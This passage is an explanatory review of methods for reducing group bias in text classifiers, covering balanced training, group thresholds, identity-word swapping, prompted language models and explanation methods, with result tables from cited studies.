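The loss is an imperfect proxy for the true positive rate. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gives every male surgeon a 60% probability of being a surgeon, and gives half the female surgeons 90% and the other half 40%. The average log loss is the same for both groups, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6. But at a threshold of 50%, the true positive rate is 100% for men and 50% for women.

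The table shows the paper's results, averaged over ten runs. The second version of the loss compares each combination with the average loss over all labels, so it also reduces differences between occupations.

| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji GAP | Bios accuracy | Bios GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1% | 0.402 | 82.2% | 0.167 |
| Down-sampling | 76.2% | 0.150 | 78.5% | 0.092 |
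| Weights | 76.2% | 0.147 | 76.2% | 0.086 |
| FairBatch | 75.8% | 0.154 | 81.8% | 0.108 |
| Loss compared within labels | 75.0% | 0.108 | 81.5% | 0.128 |
| Loss compared across labels | 75.2% | 0.115 | 81.7% | 0.127 |

On Bias in Bios, balanced training produced the smallest gaps but lowered accuracy by four to six points. FairBatch achieved most of the same reduction in the gaps and lost less than half a point of accuracy. Balanced training also has no setting for trading accuracy against fairness, whereas the losses have λ. However, FairBatch needs more data than the losses do. With 1,000 or fewer Moji tweets, it failed to produce a usable classifier, while both losses still worked.

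### Giving the classifier the group

The gated model in *Balancing out Bias*, called Gate in the earlier comparisons, has one network shared by all texts and another for each group, which can learn how that group uses words. A tweet in AAE passes through the shared network and the AAE network, and the classification layer receives the vectors that both produce.

Without balanced training, the gated model was less accurate and less fair than an ordinary classifier on Moji, with 64.8% accuracy and a GAP of 0.652, compared with 71.6% and 0.310. If its errors were symmetrical between the two sentiments, it was right about 97% of the time on the common combinations of sentiment and group and 32% on the rare ones. With balanced training, its accuracy rose to 74.9% and its GAP fell to 0.138. An ordinary classifier of similar size, also trained on balanced data, had a GAP of 0.209, so the gated model's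 extra parameters do not explain its lower GAP.

When a new author's group is unknown, the model can weight the group networks equally. The researchers also tuned these weights separately for each group on the unbalanced model, which reduced GAP on Moji to 0.071 with 73.5% accuracy. The best setting sent tweets in one dialect almost entirely through the other dialect's network. This cancels a learned bias, but it would be hard to justify to the people whose tweets are deliberately processed as the wrong dialect.

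### Different thresholds for different groups

Hardt and colleagues change only the final decision. For example, a recruiter whose classifier finds 71% of male surgeons but 54.5% of female surgeons could lower the score threshold for women until it finds 71% of the female surgeons too. This satisfies equal opportunity without retraining, though the classifier also picks more women who are not surgeons.

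Equalised odds requires the false positive rates to match too, which may take randomness. Consider an invented classifier that gives only yes-or-no answers. It wrongly picks 10% of the non-surgeons of either sex, and it finds 80% of the male surgeons but only 60% of the female ones. If 30% of all the people are surgeons, the most accurate correction leaves the women's results alone and makes the men's worse. It rejects about 26% of the men the classifier picked and accepts about 3% of those it rejected, all chosen at random. The men's rates then become

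true positives: 0.8 × 0.743 + 0.2 × 0.029 = 0.60

false positives: 0.1 × 0.743 + 0.9 × 0.029 = 0.10

No woman gains from this, but Hardt and colleagues defend the approach because it shifts the burden of poor classification onto the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data on the group the classifier serves badly. They also prove that if the original score is the best possible predictor, adjusting it afterwards gives the best classifier that meets the criterion, so retraining could not improve on it.

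The method requires knowing every new person's group, which creates legal problems. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests, and a résumé classifier might count as such a test. In Europe, as Leteno and colleagues note, the GDPR imposes stricter requirements on collecting and using protected attributes.

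Using a different threshold for each group also requires knowing each person's group, and a moderator rarely knows who wrote a post. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) examines what happens when the group label, which the original method assumes is correct, may be wrong. A recruiter who guessed gender from biographies would apply the wrong threshold whenever the guess was wrong.

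However, a classifier that isn't given the group can still infer it from other features, as it can in biographies. Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness" for this reason. An ordinary classifier may therefore already treat women and men differently. Group thresholds make the different treatment explicit, which makes it easier to audit but also easier to challenge in court.

### Swapping identity words

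Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, began with a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Their criterion, counterfactual token fairness, requires the score f to stay nearly the same when one identity word replaces another:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here x′ is the altered text and ε is the largest difference allowed. They tried three ways of meeting the criterion:

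- Blindness replaces every identity word with the same placeholder.
- Augmentation adds altered copies of the training texts, with their original labels.
- Logit pairing adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the difference between the two texts' scores before the final conversion to a probability.

They trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested on comments from another forum. The middle columns show how much the scores of harmless comments changed on average after a swap, for words used in training and words held back from it. The last two columns show the average gap between identity words in the share of comments classified correctly.

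| Method | Change, training words | Change, new words | Gap, harmless comments | Gap, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Blindness and strong logit pairing halved the gap for harmless comments but widened it for toxic ones, partly because some swaps should change the score. "That's so gay" uses an identity as an insult, while "That's so straight" does not. Garg and colleagues found 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught and the one trained with strong logit pairing missed, and they judged that 27 of these were asymmetric in this way. Weak logit pairing narrowed both gaps slightly.

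Equal scores can also both be wrong. Blindness gave the sentences about gay and straight people the same toxicity score, 0.61, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove both. Strong logit pairing gave both sentences a score of 0.14.

More recent results confirm that predictions can become more stable under identity-word swaps while error rates become less equal across groups. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to detect hate speech in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, adding training texts with swapped identity words. For comments about Black and white people, the average change in predictions after a swap fell from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But the gap in false positive rates between the two groups rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap in the share of hate speech missed rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

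Swapping identity words does nothing when only the writing style reveals the group. "Naw im cool" contains no identity word, so there is no altered copy to compare it with and the penalty is zero. The classifier can still treat "Naw" as evidence of toxicity. Swapping works partly for biographies, since changing "she" to "he" removes one sign of gender but leaves others, such as "women's health". A developer could rewrite whole tweets in another dialect, but would have to show that the tone and meaning had not changed.

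### Language models prompted to classify

A developer can also classify texts without any training, by describing the task to a large language model. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), a study by Google researchers, asked PaLM 2 whether comments were toxic and compared the probabilities that the model's next word would be "Yes" or "No". The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's last-layer vectors.

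The prompted model flagged harmless comments about Muslims 1.89 times as often as harmless comments about Christians, and those about Jews 1.48 times as often. For the classifier trained on the vectors, the ratios were 2.24 and 1.71. This classifier was more accurate overall but less fair when used without a fairness method.

The researchers then added instructions to the prompt, ranging from a general request to be as fair as possible to one that named Jewish people. False positive rates for the two groups remained about 40% higher than for Christians, and the instructions that narrowed the gap also made the classifier less accurate. Group fairness depends on many decisions taken together, but each prompt covers only one comment.

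Methods that involved training gave better results. The most effective one trained the classifier with a penalty for differences between groups in the scores of harmless comments. Another left the language model unchanged and trained a small second model to correct its scores. This correction can be applied to new texts without knowing their group. A correction trained for the smaller version of PaLM 2 also made the larger version fairer, but with a greater loss of accuracy.

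Wang and colleagues found that instructions helped more in a newer model, Qwen3-4B. They calculated each gap by adding up the groups' distances from the average across groups, in percentage points. The religious groups were Christians, Muslims and Jews.

| Classifier | Race: accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap | Religion: accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
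| BERT, trained | 78.4% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 85.9% | 5.8 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain prompt | 69.6% | 7.1 | 13.3 | 77.5% | 21.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, with examples | 70.2% | 10.0 | 11.9 | 79.5% | 19.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, fairness instruction | 70.4% | 4.3 | 11.1 | 80.5% | 4.7 | 5.1 |

The instruction cut the false positive gap between religions by more than three quarters without lowering accuracy. But the gap in overall accuracy between religions grew from 17.4 to 19.3, and the false negative gap between comments about women and men grew from 3.7 to 5.2. Trained BERT was more accurate than any of the prompts, though its false negative rates differed far more between religions. Which classifier is fairer therefore depends on whether wrongly removing comments matters more than missing abuse.

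For occupations, the gaps follow stereotypes, as they did in older classifiers. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) varied the first names in biographies and prompted each language model more than 3.5 million times. The models had higher true positive rates when a name's perceived gender matched the occupation's stereotype, though with some inconsistencies.

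Asking a model to reason step by step may reduce such bias without reversing it. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Llama 3 8B showed less occupational gender bias with this kind of prompt than with others, but the remaining bias still correlated with the pretrained model's bias at 0.97 or higher.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* tested several remedies on Llama-3.1 with biographies. Self-Debiasing lowered GAP only from 0.285 to 0.259, and DDP raised it to 0.304, although both increased accuracy by at least four points. The paper's own method, which leaves the prompt unchanged, reduced bias more. The models in these studies are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the exact gaps may not apply to those.

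Many of the strongest models are closed, so developers cannot fine-tune them freely or read their internal vectors. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) propose giving such a model specially designed prompts and using the probabilities it returns as features for a small fair classifier. This still requires the provider to reveal some form of probability.

### Whether explanations reveal unfair predictions

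An explanation method estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. Occlusion, for example, removes a word and measures the change in the score. If "Muslim" accounts for much of a toxicity score, a moderator might suspect bias. Wang and colleagues tested 16 versions of such methods on hate speech classifiers. They left out comments with slurs because a slur can be legitimate evidence of hate.

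They compared the weight each explanation gave to identity words with how much the prediction changed when they swapped those words. The best methods, including occlusion, identified many of the unstable predictions. When they used one of these methods to flag half of Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions on comments about race, the flagged predictions changed by 5.0 percentage points on average and the others by 0.1. When asked whether its predictions relied on bias, Qwen3-4B flagged only 86, and these changed less than the rest. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399, which changed by 4.4 points compared with 2.4 for the others.

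Explanations were much less useful for choosing between classifiers. Measuring the effect of swaps on a validation set was a more reliable way to predict which model would be most stable on new texts. Neither approach predicted gaps in error rates between groups better than chance, so developers who care about those gaps have to measure them directly.

The researchers also used explanations in training, by penalising a classifier for relying on identity words. This consistently narrowed the gaps in missed hate speech, usually with little loss of accuracy. Such a penalty might remove signs of bias from the explanations without removing the bias itself. This was a real risk for attention-based explanations, which became much worse at detecting unstable predictions after this training, but occlusion remained effective. Like word swapping, all these checks start from a list of identity words,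 so they would miss bias against AAE spelling or grammar.
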